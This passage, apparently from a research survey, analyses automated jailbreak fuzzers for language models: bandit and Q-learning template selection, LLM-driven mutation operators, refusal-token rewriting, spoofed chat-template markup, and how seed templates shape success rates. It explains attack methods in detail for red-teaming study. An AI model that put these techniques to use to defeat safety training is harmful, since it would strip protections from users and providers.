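MCTS-Explore is still in use; Shen and colleagues chose an adaptive version of it in 2026 for their chat-template fuzzer. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, instead describes LLM-Fuzzer as selecting templates with a UCB bandit. The same tool name may refer to different selection rules, so anyone comparing "LLM-Fuzzer" results across papers should check which rule each team ran.

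### Bandit selection in TurboFuzzLLM

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer, built at Amazon Web Services on the GPTFuzzer design, that uses a simpler rule. It stores a single estimate of how well each template's mutants do. With probability ε (epsilon), the fuzzer picks any template at random. Otherwise it makes a weighted draw, in which a template with twice the value has twice the chance. ε starts at 1, so every choice is random at first. It then shrinks by 3% at a time, reaching its minimum of 0.2 after 53 steps, and from then on one choice in five is fully random.

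After each test, the fuzzer sets the template's new value to 70% of its old value plus 30% of the latest result, which is the mutant's success rate plus 2% of the highest value in the pool. For example, a template might have a value of 0.10 when the highest value in the pool is 0.40. If its new mutant succeeds on 30% of the questions, the template's value rises to about 0.16. If the mutant fails on all of them, the value falls to about 0.07.

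UCB gives every past result the same weight, whereas under this rule older results quickly lose influence. Ten uses later, a result retains less than 3% of its original influence. That suits TurboFuzzLLM, which removes each question from the search as soon as a template succeeds on it. The remaining questions are harder on average, so a template that scored well against the full set may fail on them. However, the rule has no bonus for rarely used templates and relies on random choices to select them again.

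Goel and colleagues also replaced their bandit with tree search, and the share of 200 questions on which the fuzzer jailbroke GPT-4o within 4,000 queries fell from 98% to 72%. They report only one figure for each version, with no measure of spread. The Llama-2 experiments would suggest the opposite result, since tree search with the right modifications performed best there. Part of the reason may be that a tree with long-run averages adapts poorly when the set of questions keeps changing. The best selection rule probably depends on the rest of the fuzzer.

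### A larger test without mutation

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of selection rules from 2026, but it does not include mutation. It gave several bandit algorithms the same 70 known jailbreaks and tested them on 15 open-weight models. In the main setting, each algorithm first trained on 9,036 questions, choosing one jailbreak per question with only success or failure as feedback. The researchers then froze the trained algorithm and measured its success rate on 1,239 new questions, averaged over three runs.

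Thompson sampling did best among the algorithms that saw one result at a time. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each jailbreak, draws a value from each range and picks the jailbreak with the highest draw. It beat uniform random choice by 37 percentage points. EXP3, which assigns each jailbreak a probability and raises it after successes, beat random choice by about 27 points. The baseline for these rates is high, because the models answered about 44% of the test questions without any jailbreak.

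Much of the gain came from finding out which jailbreaks work on a particular model, since one with a poor average can still work well there. One jailbreak with among the best average records succeeded on only 6% of the questions with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. Even when the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left the ten weakest, several bandits reached about 50%, compared with about 20% for random choice.

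More elaborate rules didn't always help. In a test on unfamiliar subject areas, two of the algorithms that also considered the question's content reached only 47% and 54%, while Thompson sampling reached 85%. The researchers have no clear explanation.

Shukla and colleagues' comparison with a simpler method is less convincing. This method uses the same number of queries to try each of the 70 jailbreaks on about 129 questions, then keeps the best. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it chose a jailbreak with a success rate of 5.1%, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But they had looked for an order of questions that would mislead the simpler method. With questions in random order, 129 trials measure a success rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is normally enough to avoid such a poor choice.

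The result most relevant to fuzzing is that the success rates of algorithms that received one result at a time dropped sharply without the practice phase, when they had to learn on the 1,239 test questions themselves. They then had about 18 trials per jailbreak instead of 129. A fuzzer has six or seven selections per initial template and a growing pool, although in multi-question mode each selection brings results for up to 100 questions. Estimation is also harder for a fuzzer, because two mutants of the same template may differ widely, whereas a fixed jailbreak gives much the same result each time.

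### Before the first success

All of these rules rely on differences in reward between templates, and there are none until a mutant succeeds. While every average is zero, the UCB score reduces to c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)), which depends only on how often the fuzzer has used each template. UCB therefore always picks the least-used template, so it behaves like round-robin. MCTS-Explore does the same, because its tree contains only the root and the initial templates, all with zero reward. TurboFuzzLLM's weighted draw has no weights to use.

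In single-question mode, the first success ends the run, so a fuzzer that starts each question with a fresh pool never has earlier successes to guide its choice of template. With 77 templates and 500 queries, UCB and MCTS-Explore would try each template six or seven times. The advantage of reward-based selection in the ablations therefore can't carry over to single-question searches unless the fuzzer remembers what worked on earlier questions.

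In multi-question mode, the wait for a first success ends when a mutant succeeds on any one of the questions. This evidently happened early enough to be useful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it may not against a stronger model. If only one mutant in 1,000 succeeds on any question, about 61% of runs with 500 mutants will end without a success, and the selection rule will make no difference in those runs. The first apparent success may also be an error by the judge, in which case the fuzzer will first concentrate on a template that has not worked. Further failures will correct the average, but each uses up to 100 queries.

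TurboFuzzLLM tries to reach useful template values sooner with a warm-up stage that tests the unmodified templates and uses the results as their initial values. This helps if some of them already work on the target model. On questions like those in the 2024 LLM-Fuzzer experiment, where no initial template produced a jailbreak, the warm-up would give every template a value of zero.

A judge that grades replies on a scale can provide information before any jailbreak succeeds. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) scores each reply from 0 to 10 and counts 7 or more as a jailbreak. The basic reward is 6 for a score of 3, 20 for a score of 6 and 26 for a score of 7, so the bandit can rank one failed approach above another. It chooses among 164 strategies in a tree that groups them by similarity rather than descent. When a strategy earns a reward, the last decision on the path gets full credit,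 and each decision above it gets 85% of the credit of the one below. A near miss with one kind of role play therefore also makes the bandit more likely to try other kinds. The method depends on failures with higher scores being closer to success than flat refusals. It also uses the same evaluator for the rewards and the final success rate, so a search that exploits the evaluator's mistakes will have an inflated success rate.

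The fuzzer can also learn its preferences on a different model first. Shukla and colleagues ran the practice phase for EXP3 on Google's gemma-3-12b-it and applied the learned preferences to the larger gemma-3-27b-it. The success rate was 87%, two percentage points lower than after practice on the larger model itself. However, preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a success rate of 21% on Grok, a commercial model from xAI. The researchers note that commercial services also filter what users send, which makes it hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from the model.

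## How templates are changed

After selecting a template, the fuzzer needs to produce a new version that still reads as a coherent request. AFL can change files at random because a program that reads binary files will accept many of the results. Its havoc stage, for example, makes a series of random changes such as flipping bits, overwriting bytes and deleting blocks.

Random changes are more likely to ruin prose. Flipping the last bit of the letter b produces a c, which turns the "book club" in the bookshop template into a "cook club". Flipping a different bit gives "fook club", and most random changes to text produce nonsense like this. They can also damage the placeholder, which takes up ten of the bookshop template's 75 characters. Overwriting five characters at random damages it about half the time, and the program then can't find where to insert the question.

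Yu and colleagues rejected havoc because ungrammatical or meaningless text is unlikely to jailbreak a model. An experiment in *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect support. They trained a program to build jailbreaks by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to the question, and it had no success on either of two target models. Havoc alters existing text instead, but with both methods very few of the possible changes produce a meaningful sentence.

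### Rewriting by a language model

GPTFuzzer gives the template to a mutator model with an instruction to rewrite it. Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT as a compromise between rewriting quality and cost. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to 1.0, so the fuzzer can apply one operator to the same template repeatedly and get a different text each time. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same instruction and template would normally give the same mutant. Four of the five operators take a single template, so with 77 initial templates they could then produce only 308 different first-generation mutants, while a search on a single question may need up to 500.

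| Operator | Task of the mutator model | Length | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | write a new template in the same style with a different scenario | similar | high |
| Crossover | blend two templates into one | varies | high |
| Expand | write additional text to go in front of the template | longer | moderate, as the old text remains |
| Shorten | condense the template but keep its meaning | shorter | low |
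| Rephrase | reword every sentence but keep its meaning | similar | low |

In the bookshop example, *generate* might turn the letter from the book club into a note from a theatre group. *Crossover* might combine the letter with a template about a librarian's catalogue. *Expand* adds text to the start of a template because the researchers found that models often failed to insert new material inside one when told to. *Shorten* is also useful because repeated expansion can make a prompt too long for the target model.

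Yu and colleagues see generate and crossover as the sources of variety and the other three as ways of refining a template. The mutator model doesn't always keep what made the original template effective. In one example from their 2024 paper, generate changed a template's subject to translation and turned a passage about the model's content rules into a remark about translators' conventions, which has no obvious bearing on whether the target model will refuse. The fuzzer can detect such losses only by testing the mutant.

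Every rewrite must keep the placeholder, because without it the program would send the same text for all 100 questions and waste those queries. A text search can catch a missing placeholder before the program sends the mutant to the target model. Goel and colleagues reduced the number of invalid mutants in TurboFuzzLLM by telling the mutator model to keep the placeholder and to mark where the new template begins and ends.

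### Reusing changes that worked

TurboFuzzLLM keeps the five operators and adds five more. Two of the new ones need no mutator model because they attach fixed text, based on earlier jailbreak research, that is meant to make refusals less likely. Another works like expand but puts the new text at the end. A compatibility check prevents the fuzzer from attaching the same kind of text twice.

The other two new operators use what the search has already found. The transfer operator picks one of the ten best mutants so far and gives it to the mutator model along with its original ancestor. The model has to identify what changed between the two and make the same change to a different template. Suppose three mutations have turned a letter from a book club into a call to a radio programme with a long introduction by the presenter. The mutator model might identify that a written request became a broadcast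 and gained an introduction, and make both changes to the librarian's catalogue in a single step. The few-shot operator gives the mutator model the three best mutants from the template's own family and has it write a new version along similar lines.

Both operators depend on earlier successes, so they can't help a search that has not yet found any. They may also reduce variety, because they spread the features of a few good mutants through the pool.

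TurboFuzzLLM also has an operator that leaves the template unchanged. The fuzzer stops testing a mutant early if it fails on a small share of the questions, and this operator lets the fuzzer return to the template later and try the questions it skipped.

### Choosing an operator

LLM-Fuzzer picks one of its five operators at random, so each produces about 100 of the 500 mutants in a multi-question run. Only the choice of template can guide the search. A fuzzer could also use the judge's verdicts to learn which operators suit which templates.

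TurboFuzzLLM does this by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Here the situation *s* is the original ancestor of the selected template, and the action *m* is the operator. After each test the fuzzer updates one entry:

Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, m) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ Q(s, a))

The reward *r* is the mutant's success rate, the learning rate α is 0.4 and the discount factor γ is 0.1. The last term is the highest value that any operator has for this ancestor. For example, if crossover has a value of 0.20, the best operator has 0.30 and the new crossover mutant succeeds on 25% of the questions, the value of crossover becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.1 × 0.30), or about 0.23. If the mutant fails on every question, the value drops to about 0.13.

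The fuzzer mixes random picks with weighted draws both when it chooses a template and when it chooses how to change it. For changes, the share of random picks falls to its minimum of 20% after 16 steps, compared with 53 for templates.

In most uses of Q-learning, the last term in the formula refers to the new situation that an action leads to. In TurboFuzzLLM the situation stays the same, because a mutant has the same original ancestor as its parent. The term therefore only adds a small bonus, and the rule amounts to a separate bandit for each family of templates. Each family shares its results, but the data are still sparse. With 77 ancestors and ten operators, the table would have 770 entries, and a run of 4,000 queries probably tests only a few hundred mutants. Even so, when Goel and colleagues replaced Q-learning with random choice, the share of questions on which GPT-4o was jailbroken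 fell from 98% to 75%, and removing the transfer operator lowered it to 61%.

RLbreaker, the 2024 system by Chen and colleagues, bases each mutation on the current text instead of its ancestry. It converts the prompt into a list of numbers and feeds them to a small neural network, the agent, which gives each of GPTFuzzer's five operators a probability. The system draws an operator, has a language model apply it, queries the target model and repeats this up to five times. The agent can therefore learn sequences of operators, such as shortening a template after a crossover has made it unwieldy.

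The reward is the cosine similarity between the target model's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training. This measures how closely the two replies match in a numerical representation of their meaning. The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. It maximises the average of

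min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the new probability of the chosen operator divided by its old one, and A measures how well the choice turned out. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the agent chose crossover with a probability of 0.20, a good result gives it no reason to raise that probability above 0.24 in this update.

Chen and colleagues trained the agent on 40% of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and tested it on the rest. GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the questions.

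| Target model | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer | RLbreaker, 50 most toxic questions | GPTFuzzer, 50 most toxic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 52.5% | 15.0% | 40% | 4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 100% | 56.9% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.9% | 10.3% | 32% | 8% |

The gap is large, but the two systems also differ in their rewards and search methods, so it can't all be attributed to the choice of operator. In a narrower test, the researchers replaced the trained agent with random choice or with a language model that picked the operator, and both did notably worse. But they ran these versions directly on the test questions, while the trained agent began with templates collected during its training. If the untrained versions lacked those templates, part of their deficit comes from weaker starting templates.

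The reward also seems to be a weak predictor of success. On Llama-2-70b-chat, a competing attack called PAIR averaged a similarity of 0.70, although GPT-4 counted fewer than 1% of its attempts as successes. RLbreaker's default threshold for ending a training attempt as a success is also 0.70. On Mixtral, GPTFuzzer had a higher similarity than RLbreaker (0.79 against 0.75) but a much lower success rate. The agent evidently learned something useful from the reward, but it must often have been rewarded for replies that didn't answer the question.

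### How much each operator contributes

In the 2023 version of GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues tested the operators by running the fuzzer with one at a time. In the 2024 version, they instead removed one operator and kept the other four. Both experiments used multi-question mode on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Operator | Alone, top-1 ASR (2023) | Alone, top-5 ASR (2023) | Left out, top-1 ASR (2024) | Left out, top-5 ASR (2024) |
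|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% | 55% | 54.4% | 82.3% |
| Crossover | 47% | 72% | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| Expand | 39% | 65% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Shorten | 23% | 49% | 55.3% | 83.0% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 59% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| *All five operators* | *60%* | *87%* | *57.8%* | *85.0%* |

When each operator is run alone, crossover performs best, perhaps because it can combine the strengths of two templates. Shorten adds almost nothing to the 20% success rate that the best hand-written template achieved on the same questions without mutation. This is partly because, when shorten is the only operator, each generation condenses the text further. If each step removed a third, only about 20% of the original would remain after four generations. In the full system, expand and crossover keep adding new material for shorten to cut.

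The single-operator runs show that no single operator matches the full set, but they don't establish that the fuzzer needs all five, as Yu and colleagues conclude. Crossover and expand together, for example, might also have reached 60%. The 2023 results also include no repeat runs. If single-operator runs varied as much as the full system did in 2024, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, two runs would have to differ by more than 8 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The 24-point gap between shorten and crossover is well above that threshold, but the two-point gap between generate and expand could be due to chance.

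Removing any one operator lowers top-1 ASR by only 2.2 to 6.4 points, so the other four can mostly replace it. The losses for shorten (2.5) and rephrase (2.2) are smaller than the full system's standard deviation of 2.99. All the 2024 figures are averages of five runs, which makes them more precise than single runs, but if the reduced versions varied as much as the full system, a difference would still have to be about 4.4 points to stand out. Only the losses for expand and crossover are that large. The full system beat all five reduced versions, but it would have a one-in-six chance of doing so even if the operators made no difference.

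An operator can be useful even if removing it causes only a small loss. Generate and crossover both supply new scenarios, so either can partly replace the other. Expand is the only operator that adds text without rewriting the existing text, which may be why removing it causes the largest loss, even though expand alone did worse than crossover alone. When one operator is removed, the other four split its share of the budget, and each produces about 125 mutants instead of 100. A loss of zero would therefore mean that the removed operator is as useful as these extra attempts with the others.

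Neither design tests pairs or triples of operators. Five operators can form 31 sets, and the two experiments covered 11 of them. Testing all 31 with five runs of 50,000 queries each would take 7.75 million queries. Shorten and rephrase are the best candidates for removal if a developer wants to simplify the fuzzer, at least against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Choosing which words to change

All these operators work on whole templates and do not change the question. Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this is a weakness for an attacker, because a filter that checks the question for suspicious keywords can reject every prompt, however good the template is.

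*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageFuzz, which rewrites the harmful request itself and concentrates on the words most likely to cause a refusal. In "Who is the murderer?", it would focus on "murderer". The result is a prompt for one question instead of a reusable template.

To find the sensitive words, the system uses a surrogate, an open model whose internals it can read. The researchers look for the attention head (one of the components that relate words to one another) whose removal most disturbs the surrogate's internal pattern for requests it would refuse. They use the weight this head gives each token to estimate the token's influence on refusal. A second language model groups the highest-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and rewrites those, adjusting the surrounding words only as needed for grammar. The method avoids the problems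 of token-by-token generation because a language model writes the changes, while the token scores only determine where to make them.

If no variant succeeds, the surrogate gives each failed prompt *i* a refusal score *sᵢ*. The system then divides the next round of mutations in proportion to exp(−sᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the system favours prompts with low scores. With τ at 0.3 and ten mutations, prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get one, two and seven. This lets the search build on failed prompts, which GPTFuzzer discards.

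All this assumes that the surrogate resembles the target model. Chen and colleagues compared how different models ranked the same prompts by refusal score and found correlations that often approached 0.90. However, the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones. If the two groups were equally large, models that agreed only on which group a prompt belonged to would reach a correlation of 0.75. The models probably agree on more than that, but much of the 0.90 reflects the easy distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The correlations also compare whole prompts, so they don't show that models react to the same words.

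The researchers tested TriageFuzz on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024, using questions from HarmBench. With a limit of 25 queries per question, it succeeded on 88% to 96% of the questions across the models. The best competing method on each model succeeded on 48.5% to 81.5%, and GPTFuzzer on 3% to 74%. On the commercial model GPT-4o, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% under the same limit.

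With only 25 queries, GPTFuzzer is at a disadvantage because it cannot try each of its 77 initial templates even once. Comparing TriageFuzz with a version that chose the words at random is more informative because the rest of the system stayed the same. The random version made slower progress on all three models tested, so the token scores help. The success rates are less certain because the judge checks whether a reply violates safety policy, and a rewritten request may draw a harmful reply to a somewhat different question. Templates avoid this problem because they leave the question intact.

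### Changing the chat format

The fuzzer by Shen and colleagues changes the markup around the request but not the request's wording. It has one mutation rule for each of five parts of the chat format: the system message, the earlier conversation, the labels that show who is speaking, the markers between messages and the cue for the model to begin its reply. A language model writes most of the replacements, but new speaker labels come from a fixed list. The fuzzer can apply several rules one after another.

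A damaged format can make a model produce gibberish, so the fuzzer also tests each variant on ordinary questions. It chooses each rule with probability proportional to a score that combines the rule's past success at jailbreaking, the model's accuracy on the ordinary questions, and a UCB-style bonus for rarely used rules. To get a starting success rate for each rule, the fuzzer first tries random combinations of rules and averages the success rates of the combinations that included that rule.

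On twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of the questions on average and lowered accuracy by 1.1%. An earlier method that made cruder changes to the format lowered accuracy by more than 9.5%. The attacker in these tests controls the format, which usually means running the model on their own computer. Someone with that much control could also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

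Users of commercial services normally can't change the format, so the researchers put imitation markup into the prompt instead. This succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average of 90%. This result is more relevant to companies that offer a model as a service, because it suggests that some models treat markup typed by a user as genuine. These companies can counter the attack by removing or neutralising such markup before the text reaches the model, but this doesn't stop templates written in ordinary prose.

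## How much the initial templates decide the result

Every mutation operator works on existing text, so part of a fuzzer's success is due to the initial templates. To estimate that part, a tester needs to know how well the templates do unaltered. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested this by combining each of their 77 templates with each of 100 questions and sending the 7,700 prompts to three models. They turned off random sampling, so each model gave one fixed reply to each prompt.

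### The 77 templates before mutation

| Target model | Questions broken by at least one template | Best template | Best five together | Templates that work on an average question | Templates that broke nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, a small open model | 100 | 99% | 100% | 57.1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 version | 100 | 99% | 100% | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54 | 20% | 47% | 0.96 | 47 |

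On Vicuna-7B and ChatGPT, a single hand-written template already succeeded on 99 of the 100 questions, so fuzzing could add almost nothing. A top-1 ASR of 99% after fuzzing would mainly reflect the quality of the hand-written templates. Only Llama-2-7B-Chat left room for improvement, which is why most of the GPTFuzzer experiments use it.

The templates also differ greatly in strength. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an average of 0.96 templates worked per question, so 96 of the 7,700 prompts succeeded. The best template produced 20 of these successes. The best five produced at least 47, since together they broke 47 different questions. The other 25 working templates produced at most 49, or about two each.

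### Four starting sets, one question at a time

Yu and colleagues then ran the fuzzer on the 46 questions that none of the templates had broken on Llama-2-7B-Chat (the resistant questions). They allowed 500 queries per question and compared four sets of initial seeds. "Valid" templates had broken at least one of the 100 questions, and "invalid" ones had broken none. The last column is calculated from the others, with each failed search counted as 500 queries.

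| Initial seeds | Number of templates | Resistant questions broken | Average queries | Successes per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 5 |
| Valid only | 30 | 45 of 46 | 106 | 9 |
| Best five | 5 | 46 of 46 | 22 | 45 |
| Invalid only | 47 | 21 of 46 | 359 | 1 |

Mutants of the best five templates succeeded about 35 times as often as mutants of the invalid ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because each set had only one run and the hardest questions used up most of the queries in the slower searches. But the gap between 46 and 21 broken questions is far too large to be due to chance.

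None of the 77 templates had worked on any of these 46 questions, so all four sets started equal. The best five had worked only on other, easier questions, but their advantage carried over to the resistant ones. This is good evidence that mutants inherit their parents' effectiveness. In the bookshop example, the letter from the book club might get the assistant to reveal whether the butler survives but not who the murderer is. A reworded letter keeps most of what worked for the butler question, so it needs less improvement than a rewrite of a template that never worked.

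Masterkey, one of the methods Yu and colleagues used for comparison, had ChatGPT rewrite the best hand-written template five times without checking whether the rewrites worked. The rewrites performed about as well as the hand-written templates. A typical rewrite therefore seems to be about as strong as its original, and the fuzzer makes progress by finding the stronger ones.

The full set did worse than the valid set because it spread the search over more weak templates. Without earlier successes to guide the selection rule, about 61% of the attempts went to invalid templates. If the 30 valid templates yield nine successes per 1,000 queries and the 47 invalid ones yield one, the full set should yield about four, close to the five observed. The same arithmetic suggests that the 25 valid templates outside the best five yielded only about two per 1,000 queries, so most of the valid set's advantage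 came from those five.

The invalid set also provides a check on the judge. Its roughly 16,500 queries produced 21 apparent successes. Even if all 21 were mistakes, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about 0.13% of the replies. At that rate, it would have made one or two mistakes in the roughly 1,030 queries of the best-five searches, so most of those 46 successes should be real. This might not hold if mutants of strong templates drew more replies that confuse the judge, such as those in which the model plays the requested role but withholds the content. The invalid set's 21 successes are less certain, because an error rate well below the 2.7% measured in validation could explain all of them.

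### The same four sets in a shared run

The difference almost disappeared in multi-question mode. Yu and colleagues gave each set 50,000 queries and tested every mutant on all 100 questions, including the 54 on which the original templates could already succeed.

| Initial seeds | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 87% |
| Valid only | 47% | 90% |
| Best five | 57% | 96% |
| Invalid only | 53% | 93% |

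The invalid set, made up of templates that had produced no jailbreaks before fuzzing, ended up with a higher top-5 ASR than the full collection. The paper's table understates this set's improvement because it measures every run against the best of all 77 hand-written templates. It lists gains of 33 and 46 percentage points for the invalid set, but those templates started at zero, so their gains were 53 and 93 points.

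Better seeds didn't consistently give better results. The valid set, which consisted of the 30 templates that worked, had the lowest top-1 ASR. Each figure comes from a single run. As with the single-operator runs, a gap in top-1 ASR has to exceed about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance, and a gap in top-5 ASR probably has to be a little larger. The nine-point gap between the best and worst top-5 results is borderline, particularly since it compares the extremes of four runs. The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from better seeds, but it would have revealed an effect as large as the one in single-question mode.

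Unlike before, the fuzzer could build on a successful mutant for the rest of the run, so a success on one question helped with the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ample query budget let the invalid templates catch up, but the limit was still 500 queries per question (50,000 for 100 questions).

By a rough calculation, this can happen before the fuzzer has used 4% of its query budget. If mutants of invalid templates succeed on a resistant question about 1.3 times in 1,000 attempts, about 6% of mutants tested on all 46 resistant questions would succeed at least once. The fuzzer would then need about 17 mutants, or 1,700 queries, to get its first success. Successes probably cluster in a few good mutants, which would make the wait longer, while the 54 easier questions would make it shorter. Either way, the fuzzer soon has a working template of its own and no longer depends on the quality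 of the original ones.

So the size of the budget is only part of the explanation. Seeds matter greatly when each search starts from scratch, and much less when searches share their successes and the first success comes early. If successes were 100 times rarer, the same calculation would give a wait of about 1,700 mutants, more than three times as many as the run can test. Most runs from invalid seeds would then end without a success, and a good initial template might decide the result.

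The final scores also don't show how quickly each seed set reached them. One set may have reached 90% after 10,000 queries and another only near the end. Measuring success rates at several points during the run would show whether good seeds still reduce the number of queries needed when they no longer change the final score.

### What "invalid" seeds contain

The result for invalid seeds doesn't show that GPTFuzzer can manage without working jailbreaks, because "invalid" only means that a template failed on one particular model. Only three of the 77 templates failed completely on ChatGPT, so at least 44 of the 47 that were invalid on Llama-2-7B-Chat had worked on ChatGPT. At least 46 had worked on Vicuna-7B.

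Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for why mutation can revive such templates. The templates may be a little too weak for the target model, or Meta may have trained the model against them specifically. In the second case, rewording could be enough to get around training tied to particular phrases. Both explanations depend on the templates containing jailbreak techniques that people had already worked out. The researchers acknowledge this dependence as a limitation of their tool. The generated templates often share expressions or structures with the originals, and the fuzzer has difficulty finding new attack patterns.

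They also ran the fuzzer on the other two models, using only the templates that had failed on each. On ChatGPT, three invalid seeds were enough to produce a template that jailbroke the model on all 100 questions. On Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the three models, the single invalid seed led to a top-1 ASR of only about 40% and a top-5 ASR of just over 65%.

The researchers call the Vicuna result commendable, but it looks poor next to their figures for the original templates. On Vicuna-7B, 57 of the 77 hand-written templates work on an average question, so the average template has an ASR of about 74%. The best template from the fuzzer's full search was much weaker than that average.

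There are at least two possible reasons. With one seed in the pool, crossover has no second template to blend in until a mutant succeeds, and every later template descends from the same idea. The seed may also have been unusually bad, since it failed on every question while most other seeds worked on the same model. One run from one seed can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a low-quality start can still limit the result after a long search, even on an easy target. The Llama-2 run started with 47 different human ideas, and one good one is enough to get the search going.

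### The cost of finding the best five

The fuzzer needed only 22 queries per question when it started from the best five templates, but identifying those five had taken the full test of 7,700 prompts, or about 167 for each of the 46 resistant questions. That makes a total of about 190 queries per question, slightly more than the 178 it needed with all 77 templates and no selection.

| Initial seeds | Search, per question | Search plus an equal share of the 7,700 queries |
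|---|---|---|
| All, without a prior test | 178 | 178 |
| Valid only | 106 | 273 |
| Best five | 22 | 190 |

If all the queries from the prior test are counted in this experiment, the saving disappears. The best five templates still broke three more questions than the full set, with about the same number of queries. The prior test uses a fixed number of queries, while selection saves about 155 on every further question, so it starts to reduce the total at 50 resistant questions. With 200 equally difficult questions, the prior test and the search together would take about 12,200 queries, compared with about 35,500 for the full set.

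How many of the 7,700 queries to count toward ranking the templates also depends on what else the test is for. Yu and colleagues needed it to identify the resistant questions. A tester who wants to identify them anyway needs no extra queries to rank the templates.

A smaller prior test could be a good compromise. Trying each template on 20 questions would take 1,540 queries. A template that works on 20% of questions, like the best one on Llama-2-7B-Chat, would fail on all 20 only about 1% of the time. One that works on 7% would fail on all 20 nearly a quarter of the time, so the tester would probably miss one of the weaker templates in the best five. On a model where every template works on less than 1% of questions, a test of this size would hardly distinguish them.

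Testing templates beforehand affects comparisons between fuzzers. If one team starts from templates it has already tested on the target model and another starts from an unsorted collection, the first team's fuzzer will seem faster even if the two programs are identical.

### Initial seeds in software fuzzing

Researchers in software testing encountered the same problem earlier. Klees and colleagues found that 30 of the 32 fuzzing papers in their 2018 review started from non-empty seed files, but 19 of the 32 gave few or no details about where those files came from or what they contained. To test whether the choice of seed mattered, they ran several fuzzers from an empty file and from a valid one. Each run lasted 24 hours, and they generally repeated each combination of program, fuzzer and seed at least 30 times. The fuzzers included AFLFast, a research variant of AFL that chooses its inputs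 differently, and "blind AFL", which is AFL with its coverage tracking switched off.

| Program and fuzzer | Median crashes, empty file | Median crashes, one valid file |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, blind AFL | 0 | 5,000 |
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg, AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| nm, AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| cxxfilt, AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt, AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |

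The seed changed which fuzzer found the most crashes. On nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, AFLFast found almost three times as many crashes as AFL when both started from an empty file, but practically the same number when they started from a valid one. On FFmpeg, which processes video, blind AFL went from finding nothing to finding far more crashes than the others. Even two valid files could give very different results. AFL and AFLFast found around 100 crashes with a video the researchers had generated, and fewer than five with one downloaded from a public collection.

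These counts exaggerate the number of separate bugs. On cxxfilt, nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method had counted as different. The ranking of the fuzzers on a given program still depended on the starting file and the running time. With three sampled files as the starting inputs for nm, AFLFast was ahead after six hours and AFL was ahead after 24.

GPTFuzzer in single-question mode most closely resembles the blind version of AFL, because neither can build on partial progress. Blind AFL needs a file that is already close to causing a crash, just as the single-question search needs a template that is already close to working. AFL with coverage tracking can start from an empty file and build useful inputs step by step. GPTFuzzer can do this to a limited extent in the shared run, where a success on one question is partial progress towards the others. The comparison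 has limits, though, because AFL with coverage tracking found fewer crashes in FFmpeg from the valid file than from the empty one, and Klees and colleagues don't establish why.

*SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good seed can contribute what feedback can't. In its system, a language model reads a program's code, works out the conditions for a particular crash and writes input files that meet them. One bug in an image decoder required an image with six specific properties. AFLRun, a directed fuzzer (one that steers towards a chosen part of a program), reached the relevant function but never triggered the crash in 24 hours, because its feedback did not distinguish an input that met all but one of the conditions from one that met none. A verdict of 1 or 0 creates the same difficulty for a jailbreak fuzzer.

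On a benchmark of 23 bugs, fuzzers reached the crash 11.5 to 14.7 times faster with the new seeds than with the default ones. On a second benchmark, the new seeds led to 16 bugs that two fuzzers with default seeds never triggered. Zhu and colleagues also found that the general-purpose fuzzer AFL++ was better at triggering the chosen crashes with these seeds than AFLGo, another directed fuzzer, so the starting files made more difference than the specialised search.

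*PatchFuzz* (2025), which tests the programs that run JavaScript in web browsers, found a similar result. The researchers replaced the seeds, the method of tracking code and the mutation rules, one at a time, and gave each version seven days to reproduce 54 known vulnerabilities. The version with seeds from another collection reproduced only two, the fewest of any version.

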